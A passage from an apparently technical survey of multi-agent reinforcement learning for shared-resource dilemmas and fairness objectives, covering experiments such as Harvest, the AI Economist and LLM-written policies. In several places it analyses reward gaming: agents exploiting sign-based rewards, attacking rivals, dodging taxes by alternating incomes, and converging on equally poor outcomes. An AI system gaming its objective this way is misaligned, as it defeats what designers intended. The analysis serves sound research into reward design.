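Here ξ is 1 if the agent made a profit, 0 if it broke even and −1 if it made a loss. λ is 1 if the stock grew, 0 if it stayed the same and −1 if it shrank.

When the reward gave equal weight to profit and stock, groups settled close to the stock level that the researchers had calculated as safest, and the agents' savings grew. The researchers tested groups of up to 15 agents over 5,000 rounds, with 50 repetitions. Agents in the larger groups did not make a profit. The researchers suggest this was probably because each agent's effort had too little effect on the outcome for the agent to learn from it.

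Von der Osten and colleagues then varied the weight w and the cost of effort from 0.1 to 0.9 with groups of ten agents. At moderate costs, agents kept the stock healthy even when their reward depended mostly on profit. When effort was cheap they depleted it, and when effort was expensive the stock survived but the agents lost money. The formula applies w to profit, but the description of the experiments applies it to the stock, and the reported results fit the description. The researchers conclude that agents can be fairly greedy as long as their reward gives some weight to the stock, and that agents rewarded only for profit will exhaust it, although the listed weights do not include pure profit.

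The form of the reward makes this result less surprising than the title suggests. If x is an agent's effort, X now stands for the group's total effort, H is the total harvest and c is the cost per unit, the agent's profit is

$$\frac{x}{X}H - cx = x\left(\frac{H}{X}-c\right)$$

The part in brackets is the same for every agent, so in any round they all make a profit or all make a loss. Since ξ depends only on the sign of the profit, it is also the same for every agent, as is λ. All the agents therefore train on identical rewards. An agent that works harder than the others takes a larger share of the harvest, but its training reward does not go up. The training rewards remove the social dilemma created by the game's monetary payoffs. The agents' only remaining difficulty is working out what their own effort contributed.

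The same formula accounts for the effect of cost. At a stock of 500 and a cost of 0.5, total effort has to stay below about 130 to keep the stock from shrinking, and below about 355 to be profitable, so for a while agents can profit from overharvesting. By the time the stock has fallen to 250, effort of up to about 208 is sustainable but only effort below 177 is profitable. Agents that merely avoid losses would then let the stock recover. At a cost of 0.2, every effort the game permits is profitable at a stock of 500, and the profit signal gives no warning. (These figures use the paper's parameter table. A figure caption swaps two of the constants, which changes the numbers but not the pattern.)

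Using only the sign of the change also creates a loophole. Agents receive a total of 8λ if the stock grows slightly for nine rounds and loses all that growth in the tenth, but 0 if they hold it exactly at its best level. The groups oscillated around the best level, and the loophole may have contributed, although random exploration could produce the same pattern.

Zhu and Kirley (2019), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in a Common-Pool Resource System*, brought neural networks to this line of work. Their agents also weigh personal wealth against a measure of whether the resource is being depleted. They first used deep Q-networks, which choose from a fixed list of harvesting efforts, and found significant shortcomings. They then used deep deterministic policy gradient, which can output any effort within a range, and the agents did significantly better on both the economic and ecological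 goals.

One possible reason is that the efforts that are both profitable and sustainable occupy a narrow band, 7% of the available choices in von der Osten and colleagues' version, and a coarse list of actions may miss it. But the learning algorithm changed along with the set of actions, so the improvement could have come from either. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the ecological part of the reward, which would require running the same learners with its weight set to zero.

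### Preservation by removing rivals

Agents can also preserve a stock without a sustainability term if they find a way to reduce the number of harvesters. In the lake model without a stock reward, N agents leave a stock of 100/(N + 1). Ten agents leave 9 fish and catch 3.3 per step in total, while four leave 20 and catch 6.4. Perolat and colleagues saw something similar in Harvest, where twelve agents were rewarded only for apples.

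The agents began by moving at random. Over about the first 900 episodes, they learned to head for areas with more apples and stopped using their beams, which brought them no benefit. Apples stayed plentiful, and the total harvest was close to its peak. Then the agents became so skilled at harvesting that they picked apples faster than the orchard could recover. At the worst point, they collected less than half as much per episode as they had at the start, and by about halfway through an episode there was nothing left to regrow.

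After about 1,500 episodes, agents discovered that when apples were scarce they could remove a competitor with the beam and eat the apples it would have eaten. Over time, they did this even when apples were increasingly abundant. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered and slightly passed their original levels. With fewer agents in play at any moment, the orchard had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, final sustainability was considerably lower. The recovery was a real rise in task reward, so it meets the definition of a coordination gain, but the agents had coordinated only in the sense that they had settled into a pattern of attacking one another that happened to preserve the apples.

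They also estimated an agent's return under a policy that uses the beam and under one that does not. Late in training, using the beam gave an agent a higher return whatever the others did, so in equilibrium every agent uses it. The group's average return was highest when seven agents did not use it.

Returns became less equal when some agents could keep others out. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a working beam. It took over a small territory and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven depleted the rest of the map and earned less. In another, all the agents had beams but walls divided the map into regions, and returns were more unequal when the regions had fewer entrances. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the reward for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up.

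Economists argue for private property on the grounds that an owner conserves a stock because nobody else can take what the owner leaves. A designer who looked only at the health of the orchard might therefore prefer a map where one agent owns the orchard and the other eleven are poor.

Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski, working at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, looked for a less violent solution. They considered adding a sustainability term to the rewards, as Zhu and Kirley had done, but judged it unrealistic, since most real commons problems will not be solved by persuading people to want less. Instead, they kept the rewards unchanged and gave each of ten agents in a copy of Harvest a reputation score that the others could see. An agent lost reputation when it picked an apple, and lost more if the apple was isolated. It gained reputation when it passed near an apple without taking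 it. In some versions it also lost reputation for hitting another agent with its beam. The researchers hoped agents would learn to remove greedy agents but not restrained ones.

Reputation slightly reduced the use of the beam but had a negligible effect on rewards, sustainability and equality. Removing the beam affected all three far more. It was not clear that greedier agents got hit more often. Dougherty and colleagues suggest that the agents may have behaved too much alike for the scores to be informative. They describe one trial for each condition, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

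Another possible explanation is that agents could tell from the scores which neighbours to punish but had little incentive to do so. Punishment was a public good, since an agent that removes a greedy neighbour spends its own time aiming, while everyone nearby shares the apples saved. Removing a restrained neighbour reduces competition just as much in the short term.

Adding the same reputation score to the reward would have given agents a reason for restraint, but they could have exploited it easily. An agent gains reputation by passing an apple without taking it, so it could walk back and forth beside an isolated apple and keep collecting points.

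### Incentives and allocations from outside

A regulator can pay agents for conservation or decide how much each may use, which changes what they earn but not what they want. Pelcner, do Carmo Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-based MARL Approach for Commons Dilemmas in Property-based Environments*, studied payments in a simulated farming community. Each landowner divides its land between crops and habitat for pollinators. More habitat lowers the owner's immediate profit but helps sustain the whole community. The landowners already give some weight to the shared goal, and in mixed communities this weight varies between landowners.

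A regulating program simulates many possible incentives, predicts each landowner's response using neural networks trained on the landowners' past behaviour, and offers the incentive that looks best. Compared with a standard reward-shaping method, this approach cut spending on incentives by 50% and raised the landowners' achievement of their own goals by 5%, while the number of pollinators was 6.7% above the target. It also spent up to 23% less than an existing method in which agents learn to share rewards.

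Spending matters a great deal if the agents stand for farmers and the points for public money, but hardly at all when the agents are just programs, because a designer can add points to a reward without spending money. The target also limits the damage a large weight could do, because the regulator has no reason to pay for more pollinators once there are enough. But the landowners in these experiments were learning programs too, and real landowners might learn to hold out for a larger payment.

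Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used human players in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. Four people share a pool of 200 units. In each round, a manager allocates units from the pool to the players, and each player chooses how many to return and keeps the rest. The returned units grow by 40%. The pool cannot exceed 200 units, and the game ends if it empties. To hold the pool steady, players have to return 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what they receive, so from a full pool the group can keep about 57 units per round indefinitely.

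The researchers first compared simple rules for the manager. When it gave everyone equal shares, players could keep everything and rely on the others, and only 5% of games lasted the full 40 rounds. When it gave shares in proportion to what each player had last returned, 60% of games lasted that long, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing once received nothing afterwards, so had nothing to return. Often one player ended up alone with the pool, much like the owner of a walled region in Harvest.

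Koster and colleagues then trained neural networks to imitate human players and used them to train a manager by reinforcement learning. The manager's reward was the total that players kept over the whole game, with no term for the pool or for equality. With new human players, it produced about 150% more surplus than the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient fell from just under 0.4 to just over 0.2. Equal shares gave a coefficient of about 0.1, but only because everyone had little.

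The learned manager withheld units from players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then drew them back in with a generous offer. It was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. All four players were still active at the end of roughly 36% of its games, compared with 30% under a half-equal, half-proportional rule. It improved total surplus much more than the chance that all four players would stay active.

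The researchers used this behaviour to build a simpler rule that anyone can inspect. With R units in the pool, the manager allocates a fraction (R/200)²² of them equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. It divides only about 10% of the pool equally at 180 units, about a third at 190, and all of it at 200. In a second experiment, this rule produced about as much surplus as the learned manager, with less inequality. A manager retrained on more data later produced somewhat more surplus than the simple rule, again with greater inequality.

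Players preferred the simple rule and rated it fairer and easier to understand. But they had read an explanation of how it worked, while those who played under the learned manager were told only its goal, so the explanation may account for some of the preference.

Like the planner at the lake, the manager had a long-run objective and controlled the whole pool. It needed no separate reward for preserving the pool, because emptying it would have ended the surplus. Koster and colleagues note that players in their game cannot draw freely from the pool, as fishers or the agents in Harvest can, so the manager in effect sets quotas. The same allocation policy could not be applied where nobody can enforce a quota, because the manager would not control how much each player takes.

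## Objectives that tie fairness to efficiency

An equality penalty is zero whenever all agents receive the same reward, however low, so agents can satisfy it by lowering the rewards of those who are better off. Several researchers have tried to prevent this with objectives that count fairness only in combination with the group's total reward. All of these objectives rank equal high rewards above equal low ones, but only some always treat it as an improvement when one agent gains and no other loses.

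### Three outcomes under four objectives

Take four agents and three possible outcomes. In "all at 1", every agent has a return of 1. In "all at 10", every agent has 10. In "one at 25", one agent has 25 and the other three still have 10.

Suppose four agents can reach three outcomes: all receive a return of 1, all receive 10, or one receives 25 and the others 10. A penalty equal to the Gini coefficient is 0 for both equal outcomes and 90/440, or about 0.20, for the unequal one. The penalty gives the agents no reason to leave the outcome where all receive 1. It also ranks the unequal outcome last, although no agent does better in either of the others.

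Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, train each agent on a fair-efficient reward instead. If $u_i$ is agent i's average task reward per step so far and $\bar u$ is the average of this over the group, the reward is

$$\hat r_i = \frac{\bar u/c}{\varepsilon + |u_i/\bar u - 1|}$$

The numerator grows with the group's average. The constant c, the largest task reward an agent can get in one step, only sets the scale. The denominator grows as the agent moves further above or below that average. Jiang and Lu set ε to 0.1, which keeps the denominator above zero.

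If we treat the returns in the example as averages and set c to 25, each agent's reward is 0.4 when all four have returns of 1 and 4 when all four have returns of 10, so this reward distinguishes the two equal outcomes. When one agent has 25 and the others have 10, the group's average is 13.75, and the reward is 0.60 for the rich agent and 1.48 for each of the others. All four therefore get a higher reward when everyone has 10, including the rich agent, which would have to discard 15 points to reach that outcome.

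Jiang and Lu prove that the best joint policy under this reward uses every resource and shares it equally. The proof assumes that agents can divide a spare resource among themselves in any proportion. If the four agents could split the extra 15 points equally, each would have 13.75 points and a reward of 5.5, which is higher than when each has 10 points. If only one agent can reach the extra points, the agents earn more reward by leaving them uncollected.

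Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rule this out from the start. They use social welfare functions, which turn everyone's returns into one score, and impose three requirements. Swapping two agents' returns must leave the score unchanged. Moving reward from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, must raise it. The score must also rise whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. The generalized Gini welfare function meets all three. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

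$$w_1R_{(1)} + w_2R_{(2)} + \dots + w_NR_{(N)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_N > 0$$

Zimmer and colleagues give the worst-off agent the largest weight and halve the weight at each rank above it. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the score is 0.94 when all four agents have 1, 9.4 when all have 10, and 10.3 when one has 25 and the others have 10. They also use α-fairness, which sums $R^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ over the agents. At their α of 0.9, an extra point counts about eight times as much for an agent with 1 as for an agent with 10. α-fairness ranks the three outcomes in the same order.

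Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) chose a simpler formula for *The AI Economist*, a simulated economy in which a planner sets taxes. The planner's objective is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, W, and equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled to be 0 when one agent has everything. With D again standing for the sum of the gaps between agents, the product simplifies to

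$$\left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\right)W = W - \frac{D}{2(N-1)}$$

With four agents, all at 1 scores 4 and all at 10 scores 40. Raising one agent from 10 to 25 gives 55 − 90/6, which is also 40. The scores tie because the formula is a generalized Gini function, with weights of 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0 from the poorest of the four agents to the richest. The richest agent's weight is zero in a group of any size, so the planner is indifferent when that agent alone gains or loses, as long as it remains the richest. (Without the rescaling, the richest of four agents has a weight of 1/4, and one agent at 25 with the rest at 10 scores 43.75, more than the 40 for all at 10.) The product also stays finite when the total is zero or negative, where E behaves badly.

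Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, leave the rewards alone and change how each agent learns from them. Their method, FCGrad, calculates two gradients for each agent. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises an objective fastest. One gradient, $g_{\text{ind}}$, is for the agent's own expected return and the other, $g_{\text{col}}$, is for the group's average. If the two broadly agree, the agent follows a weighted sum of them. If their inner product is negative, a step along one would lower the other objective. The agent then takes the gradient of whichever objective has the lower value and removes the part that conflicts. For an agent that earns less than the average, the update is

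$$g = g_{\text{ind}} - k\,g_{\text{col}}, \qquad k = \frac{g_{\text{col}}\cdot g_{\text{ind}}}{g_{\text{col}}\cdot g_{\text{col}}}$$

For example, if the agent's own gradient is (2, 1) and the group's is (−1, 0), the update is (0, 1), which helps the agent without hurting the group.

FCGrad does not score outcomes, so ranking those in the example requires an assumption about how agents move between them. Suppose the four agents can move in small steps from all having a return of 1 to all having 10, and then to one having 25 while the other three stay at 10. The gradients never conflict along this path, so the agents follow it to the end. They do not turn back, because that would lower the group's average return.

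| Objective | All at 1 | All at 10 | One at 25 | Preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Tie between the equal outcomes |
| Fair-efficient reward, group average | 0.4 | 4 | 1.26 | All at 10 |
| Generalized Gini welfare | 0.94 | 9.4 | 10.3 | One at 25 |
| Equality times total | 4 | 40 | 40 | Tie between all at 10 and one at 25 |
| FCGrad | No score | No score | No score | One at 25, if reachable in small steps |

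### Agents that step aside

To maximise the fair-efficient reward, an agent must earn when it is behind and hold back when it is ahead, which is hard for a single policy to learn. Jiang and Lu therefore give each agent a controller that chooses among four sub-policies every 25 or 50 steps. Only the controller trains on the fair-efficient reward. One sub-policy trains on the task reward, while the other three train instead to act unpredictably and to visit situations in which the controller would be likely to choose them, which makes them different from each other. Agents can estimate the group's average earnings by repeatedly comparing figures with their neighbours.

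In Jiang and Lu's job-scheduling task, four agents share a grid with one resource, and whichever agent stands on it earns 1 point per step. Their second task has ten agents of different sizes and speeds that eat "ghosts". An agent grows and speeds up with each ghost it eats, so early leads tend to widen. Jiang and Lu call this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer. They measure inequality by the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the agents' rewards divided by the mean. They average their results over five training runs.

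| Training in Jiang and Lu | Jobs: resource in use | Jobs: CV | Ghosts: total eaten | Ghosts: CV | Ghosts: worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 96% | 1.57 | 791 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 702 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Group average | 84% | 0.75 | 527 | 0.86 | 2 |
| Fair-efficient, one policy | 57% | 0.22 | 251 | 0.06 | 23 |
| Fair-efficient, controller | 90% | 0.17 | 830 | 0.06 | 79 |

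In job scheduling, the controller greatly reduced inequality but lowered resource use by 6 percentage points. It caused no such loss in the ghost task. There, ten agents of similar size together ate slightly more than a selfish group with a few very large agents, although the difference is within the variation between runs.

Jiang and Lu's inequity-aversion baseline may be weaker than it looks. It uses the weights of Hughes and colleagues but compares only rewards on the current step, without running scores, so it penalizes agents in job scheduling even when they take turns fairly.

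A third task, a manufacturing plant, makes equality directly useful. Five agents collect gems to make five different parts, and a finished product needs one of each, so the number of products equals the smallest number of parts that any agent makes. Agents with the controller made enough parts for 48 products, compared with 19 for selfish agents and 23 for the best baseline.

Jiang and Lu also found that an agent below the average mostly chose the sub-policy that earns reward, while an agent above it mostly chose one of the others. When they fixed three ghosts in the middle of the map, those other sub-policies took the agent into different corners, away from the ghosts. Replacing them with random movement changed the total very little, although the worst-off agent's count fell from 79 to 66. Sharing in this task therefore consists largely of leaving ghosts alone, which works because they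 remain for other agents to eat.

### Equal at the bottom

The table shows that, under the fair-efficient reward, ghost-eating agents with a single policy shared the ghosts as evenly as those with the controller but ate less than a third as many. Jiang and Lu explain that a single policy has trouble learning efficiency from this reward.

The reward's incentives may also contribute. Suppose nine of ten agents have each fallen to an average of 5 while the tenth still has 10. Leaving out c, the tenth agent's reward is 5.5/0.918, or about 6. If it falls to 5 as well, its reward rises to 50. Once all ten are at 5, an agent that climbs back to 10 alone would see its reward drop from 50 to about 6. With ε at 0.1, almost any equal level is stable, because an agent that improves alone moves away from the average much faster than it raises the average. Jiang and Lu's proof concerns the best joint policy,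 and independent learners may settle at a much worse one.

Zimmer and colleagues saw such a collapse when they tried Jiang and Lu's method on simulated traffic, where nine agents each controlled the lights at one junction to reduce waiting times. The researchers first trained the earning sub-policy alone for 400 episodes, and it did about as well as selfish training. Once the controllers began choosing among sub-policies, performance fell until the method's total waiting time was the worst of any tested, worse than choosing lights at random. The researchers suggest that several agents chose a bad sub-policy at once and lowered the average, and that the others then chose bad sub-policies too in order to stay close to it. They call this a vicious circle and report it in several domains. The strategy is degenerate because the agents became more equal by making everyone wait longer.

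In traffic, unlike in the ghost task, a junction that does badly leaves nothing behind for other junctions to use. The fair-efficient reward also assumes that task rewards are positive. If waiting times make $\bar u$ negative and c is positive, an agent's reward rises as it moves away from the average, so anyone applying the formula to traffic has to shift the rewards first. A mistake in the shift could also ruin performance, but it would not explain a collapse in tasks with positive rewards.

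### Weighting the worst-off

Zimmer and colleagues train agents to optimize a welfare function directly. Each agent estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out for the people or junctions it serves, and shares these estimates with the other agents. The welfare function determines the weight of each estimate. The generalized Gini function gives the most weight to improvements for the worst-off.

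Their agents also learn to collect reward before they learn to share. Each has a self-oriented policy, trained on its own return, and a team-oriented policy, trained on the welfare function. The team-oriented policy receives as input the self-oriented policy's action and the returns of the agent's neighbours, so an agent that has fallen behind can copy that action. At first the agent always acts on the self-oriented policy, but the probability that it does so falls steadily, reaching zero halfway through training. A single network trained first on the agent's own return and then on the welfare function lost much of what it had learned about collecting reward.

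In job scheduling, agents trained this way on the generalized Gini function used the resource 91% of the time, compared with 100% for selfish agents. The CV fell from 1.64 to 0.12, and the worst-off agent's share rose from 0 to 0.20 points per step, close to the 0.25 that a perfect split would give. When Jiang and Lu's method was rerun in the same code, its agents used the resource 93% of the time, with a CV of 0.37.

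These gains depended on agents sharing their estimates with the whole group during training. When agents could share estimates only with neighbours, the generalized Gini agents had a CV of 1.07 and the worst-off agent got 0.02. The α-fair agents, with a CV of 1.61, were about as unequal as selfish ones. Jiang and Lu's method was the most equal of the three, with a CV of 0.84, but its agents used the resource only 72% of the time.

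In the ghost task, the generalized Gini agents achieved a higher total and greater equality than Jiang and Lu's method. Zimmer and colleagues also report that their selfish agents did almost twice as well as Jiang and Lu's selfish agents because of ordinary improvements such as normalized inputs. Jiang and Lu's finding that fair agents eat slightly more than selfish ones may therefore be partly due to a weak selfish baseline.

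One variant of the task resembles the choice between all at 10 and one at 25. Only the first two of the ten agents could collect one of the three resources on the map. Under Jiang and Lu's method, those two collected no more than anyone else. Agents trained on α-fairness collected a lot of the restricted resource. Their total was higher and their poorest agent was better off, but their CV was also higher. A comparison by CV alone would therefore favor Jiang and Lu's method, even though it left food uncollected.

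In the traffic task, generalized Gini agents had the lowest waiting times of all the methods, including selfish agents and an optimized fixed cycle of lights. The researchers could not apply α-fairness there because it requires positive returns. They report no cases of agents gaming the welfare functions. With strictly positive weights, an agent can raise the score by making someone worse off only if someone else gains, though a designer can still choose weights that allow a very unequal outcome.

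### Taxes and a planner

In *The AI Economist*, agents gather materials, trade them and build houses. Each agent is rewarded for its own utility, which rises with income and falls with labour, but not for equality. Their incomes diverge because they differ in skill. A separate learner, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket and divides the revenue equally among everyone.

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with a free market, US federal income-tax rates and a formula based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's work. The planner improved the product of equality and productivity by 16% over the Saez formula, the best of these baselines. The product can rise while total income falls, so this figure does not show how much productivity fell under the planner. In tests with human participants, a learned tax did about as well as the Saez formula on the same trade-off.

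The agents learned to lower their average tax rate by alternating between high and low incomes. This works when the rate on additional income falls as income rises. For example, a tax might take 50% of the first 10 coins in a period and 10% of the rest. An agent that earns 10 coins in each of two periods then pays 10 in total, while an agent that earns 20 in one period and none in the other pays 6. Zheng and colleagues report that the learned taxes performed well despite this behaviour. The planner was learning at the same time, so it could adjust the rates in response, which a fixed auxiliary term cannot do.

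Because the richest agent has zero weight, its own lost income does not directly lower the planner's score. If a high tax leads that agent to work less, the score falls only because there is less revenue to share out and the agent builds and trades less with others.

### When an agent's interest and the group's conflict

Kim and Sycara tested FCGrad in Coins, Cleanup and Harvest, which they changed to favour some agents. In their version of Coins, 15 of every 16 coins are green on average. In Cleanup and Harvest, two of the four agents start near the apples and two start farther away. They compared FCGrad with three other ways of combining the two gradients, and with training agents on their own reward, on the group's average reward, or with inequity aversion. They averaged results over four training runs. The table shows Gini coefficients, so lower values are more equal.

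| Training in Kim and Sycara | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Group average | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted sum of gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

(Two players with non-negative returns cannot have a Gini coefficient above 0.5, so some of the selfish players in Coins must have finished below zero.)

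In Cleanup, FCGrad matched the average return of agents trained on the group's average and had the best return for the worst-off agent, so fairness did not visibly reduce the average return. In Harvest, FCGrad did best on every measure of return the paper used. Agents trained with inequity aversion had slightly more equal returns there, but those returns were low.

The weighted sum is FCGrad without the conflict rule. It amounts to training each agent on a mixture of its own reward and the group's average, as in reward sharing. In Coins and Cleanup, most of the gain in equality over group-average training came from this mixture, and the rest came from the conflict rule. In Harvest, the rule accounted for more of the gain. Kim and Sycara do not report how much the Gini coefficients varied between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

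Equalising the returns greatly reduces their total in their version of Coins. Of 32 coins, about 30 are green and 2 are red. If each player takes only its own colour, the returns are 30 and 2. Each green coin that the red player takes instead gives it 1 point and lowers the green player's return by 3, which is the point it would have earned plus the penalty of 2. The returns become equal, at 9 each, when the red player takes seven green coins. The total then falls by 44%, from 32 to 18. Kim and Sycara acknowledge that fairness requires a sacrifice here, but they show the returns only as curves.

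Whether equality is worth a lower total return depends on the objective. Suppose two players can receive either 2 and 30 or 9 each. A generalized Gini function with weights of 1/2 for the poorer player and 1/4 for the richer one gives the unequal outcome 8.5 and the equal outcome 6.75. Moving to the equal outcome takes three points from the richer player for every point the poorer one gains, so it would score higher only if the poorer player's weight were more than three times the richer player's. The product of equality and total return, which with two players is twice the lower return, is 18 for the equal outcome and 4 for the unequal one.

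FCGrad has two theoretical guarantees. A small enough step never lowers the agent's own expected return or the group's, and the gap between the two returns shrinks to zero as long as conflicts keep recurring, which Kim and Sycara concede may not happen in practice. Two players who already collect only their own colours cannot satisfy both guarantees, because they would have to reduce the total to become equal. If the near-equal result in Coins does involve such a loss, the players must have reached equality before they learned to collect efficiently, or taken steps too large or noisy for the first guarantee to cover.

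They report no gaming. FCGrad adds no auxiliary score for an agent to raise, but it relies on each agent's learned estimates of its own return and the group's. If those estimates are wrong, the agent can favour the wrong objective.

### Unequal teams with one shared reward

Inequality can also arise when agents have no conflict of interest. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, trained three pursuers to catch an evader. A capture earned 50 points, and each step without one subtracted 0.1. When only the pursuer that caught the evader received the 50 points, each chased it alone, and their success rate fell quickly once they were no faster than the evader. When all three received the team's reward, they learned to work together and kept catching the evader even at half its speed.

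They did so by taking fixed roles. Two pursuers herded the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. All three received the same training reward, so they were unequal only in how many captures they made. That inequality matters only if a capture stands for something that individuals value, such as income or credit. Kim and Sycara's Cleanup agents divided the work in a similar way when they trained on the group's average reward, with one agent mostly cleaning while another took most of the apples.

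Grupen and colleagues measure fairness by the mutual information between an agent's identity and its reward. They call a team exactly fair if this is zero, meaning that knowing an agent's identity does not help predict its reward. A team can therefore be exactly fair even if returns are unequal in every episode. For example, if one agent gets 25 in each episode and the others get 10, the team is exactly fair when each agent is equally likely to get the 25, but unfair when the same agent always gets it.

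One way to make a team of pursuers fair is to give them all the same policy network with the same parameters, so that if two pursuers swap positions, they also swap actions. As long as the pursuers are equally fast and equally likely to start in each position, any sequence of events is exactly as likely as the same sequence with the two swapped. Each pursuer therefore has the same chance of each reward. In experiments, this spread captures much more evenly among the pursuers.

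How much fairness reduced success depended on the pursuers' speed relative to the evader's. With identical networks, success dropped sharply once the pursuers' speed fell below 0.9 times the evader's, because slow pursuers need to divide the roles of herding and catching. Grupen and colleagues then tried a softer version, which gives each pursuer its own network and penalizes it when its heading differs from the others'. With this penalty, fairness reduced success little or not at all down to a relative speed of about 0.8. Below that, success fell quickly under stronger penalties, while moderate ones maintained it down to about 0.7 with slightly less fairness. The largest penalty did worse than identical networks.

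The fairness measure is also misleading at low speeds. Even the teams with fixed roles scored as fairer when they became too slow to catch anything, because all three pursuers failed equally. A greedy strategy, in which every pursuer runs straight at the evader, also scored as very fair but made few captures. Equal failure gets a good fairness score, just as having every agent at 1 avoids an equality penalty, so the score means little without the capture rate.

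Fairness may require a smaller loss of success than Grupen and colleagues measured. Their pursuers use identical networks, so they choose the same heading in the same state. This rules out all roles, whereas exact fairness rules out only those that depend on a pursuer's identity. For example, the nearest pursuer could make the catch while the others herd, and over many random starts each would catch equally often. Grupen and colleagues did not test such a policy, which would show how much of the lost success comes from fairness and how much from forbidding roles.

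## Showing social measures to a language model that writes the policies

Most of the methods so far change the reward that agents learn from. When a language model writes and revises the agents' program, the agents do not learn, and the designer instead chooses which results to show the model. *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Gallego, 2026; titled *Beyond Scalar Rewards* in the version presented at ICML 2026) compared showing the model only the average reward with also showing it efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. With the extra measures, the programs earned more in Cleanup and shared the reward more evenly, but the average reward in Gathering hardly changed.

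### One program and three revisions

The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. It receives a description of the game, a list of the data a program may read, and some ready-made functions, such as one that finds the shortest path to an apple. It also gets a working example, in which an agent walks to the nearest apple and never cleans or attacks. The model then writes a function that takes the state of the game and an agent's number and returns that agent's next action. All ten agents run this same function, but it can give them different jobs, such as making agents 0 to 2 clean.

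A checker rejects programs that attempt dangerous operations such as opening files, and a 50-step trial catches crashes. The ten agents then play 1,000-step episodes from five random starting points. The model revises its program based on the results, three times in all. Gallego ran the whole process three times per condition, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google.

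The programs can read the entire map, including every agent's position and every cell of waste, whereas the learning agents of Hughes and colleagues saw only a window around themselves. However, the description of Cleanup omits the rule that waste stops apples from growing. It names the game, so the model may have learned the rule from published papers.

The instruction in both conditions is to maximise reward per agent. The social measures come with short definitions but no instruction to raise them. U gives the model no new information, because with ten agents and 1,000 steps it equals the average reward divided by 100. The new information is E, S, P and the wording of the definitions.

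### The scores

The table gives averages after three revisions, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Game and model | Feedback | U | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini | Reward only | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) | 0.13 (−0.47 to 0.47) | 386 (186 to 503) |
| Cleanup, Gemini | With social measures | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) | 0.54 (0.33 to 0.67) | 433 (297 to 501) |
| Cleanup, Claude | Reward only | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) | −0.47 (−0.66 to −0.11) | 233 (225 to 245) |
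| Cleanup, Claude | With social measures | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) | 0.09 (−0.15 to 0.55) | 295 (209 to 456) |
| Gathering, Gemini | Reward only | 4.58 (4.48 to 4.63) | 0.97 (0.97 to 0.97) | 503 (502 to 503) |
| Gathering, Gemini | With social measures | 4.59 (4.50 to 4.65) | 0.97 (0.97 to 0.97) | 503 (501 to 505) |
| Gathering, Claude | Reward only | 3.47 (3.39 to 3.56) | 0.72 (0.61 to 0.87) | 403 (314 to 500) |
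| Gathering, Claude | With social measures | 3.53 (1.60 to 4.58) | 0.84 (0.63 to 0.94) | 453 (356 to 502) |

In Cleanup, showing the social measures raised U by 54% with Gemini and 20% with Claude. Revising the first drafts on reward alone also raised the average, from 0.45 to 1.79 with Gemini and from −1.01 to 1.14 with Claude.

With three runs per condition and overlapping ranges, the gains could be due to chance. If each range covers all three runs, as the figures suggest, the middle value can be calculated from the average and the two extremes. Gemini's runs in Cleanup then had a U of about 1.16, 1.64 and 2.57 with reward alone, and 1.44, 3.32 and 3.49 with the social measures. If the social measures made no difference, an ordering at least this favourable to them would still occur one time in five. The same is true of Claude's runs. For both models taken together, the probability is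 about one in twelve.

Gallego later used the same system, with the social measures shown, as the starting point for a follow-up study. In Cleanup it averaged a U of 1.93 and an E of 0.17 with Gemini, and a U of 0.86 with Claude. These scores are closer to the original results with reward alone than to those with social measures. The follow-up may have given the models less time to reason before writing code, which could explain some of the drop, but the drop is still a reason to treat the 54% as provisional.

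In Gathering, Gemini had almost no room to improve, because it reached 95% of the maximum on reward alone. The map has about 120 apple spots, each of which refills after 25 steps, so the group can collect at most about 4.8 apples per step. Claude's average was nearly the same with and without the social measures, but its runs varied much more with them. By the same arithmetic, the three runs with the measures had a U of 1.60, 4.41 and 4.58, while all three on reward alone were close to 3.5. Three runs are too few to show whether the measures caused the 1.60 result.

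Sustainability (S) ignores how much agents collect, so a high S in Gathering was not a sign that agents did well. A simple Q-learner had the highest S, 508, but its U was only 0.77.

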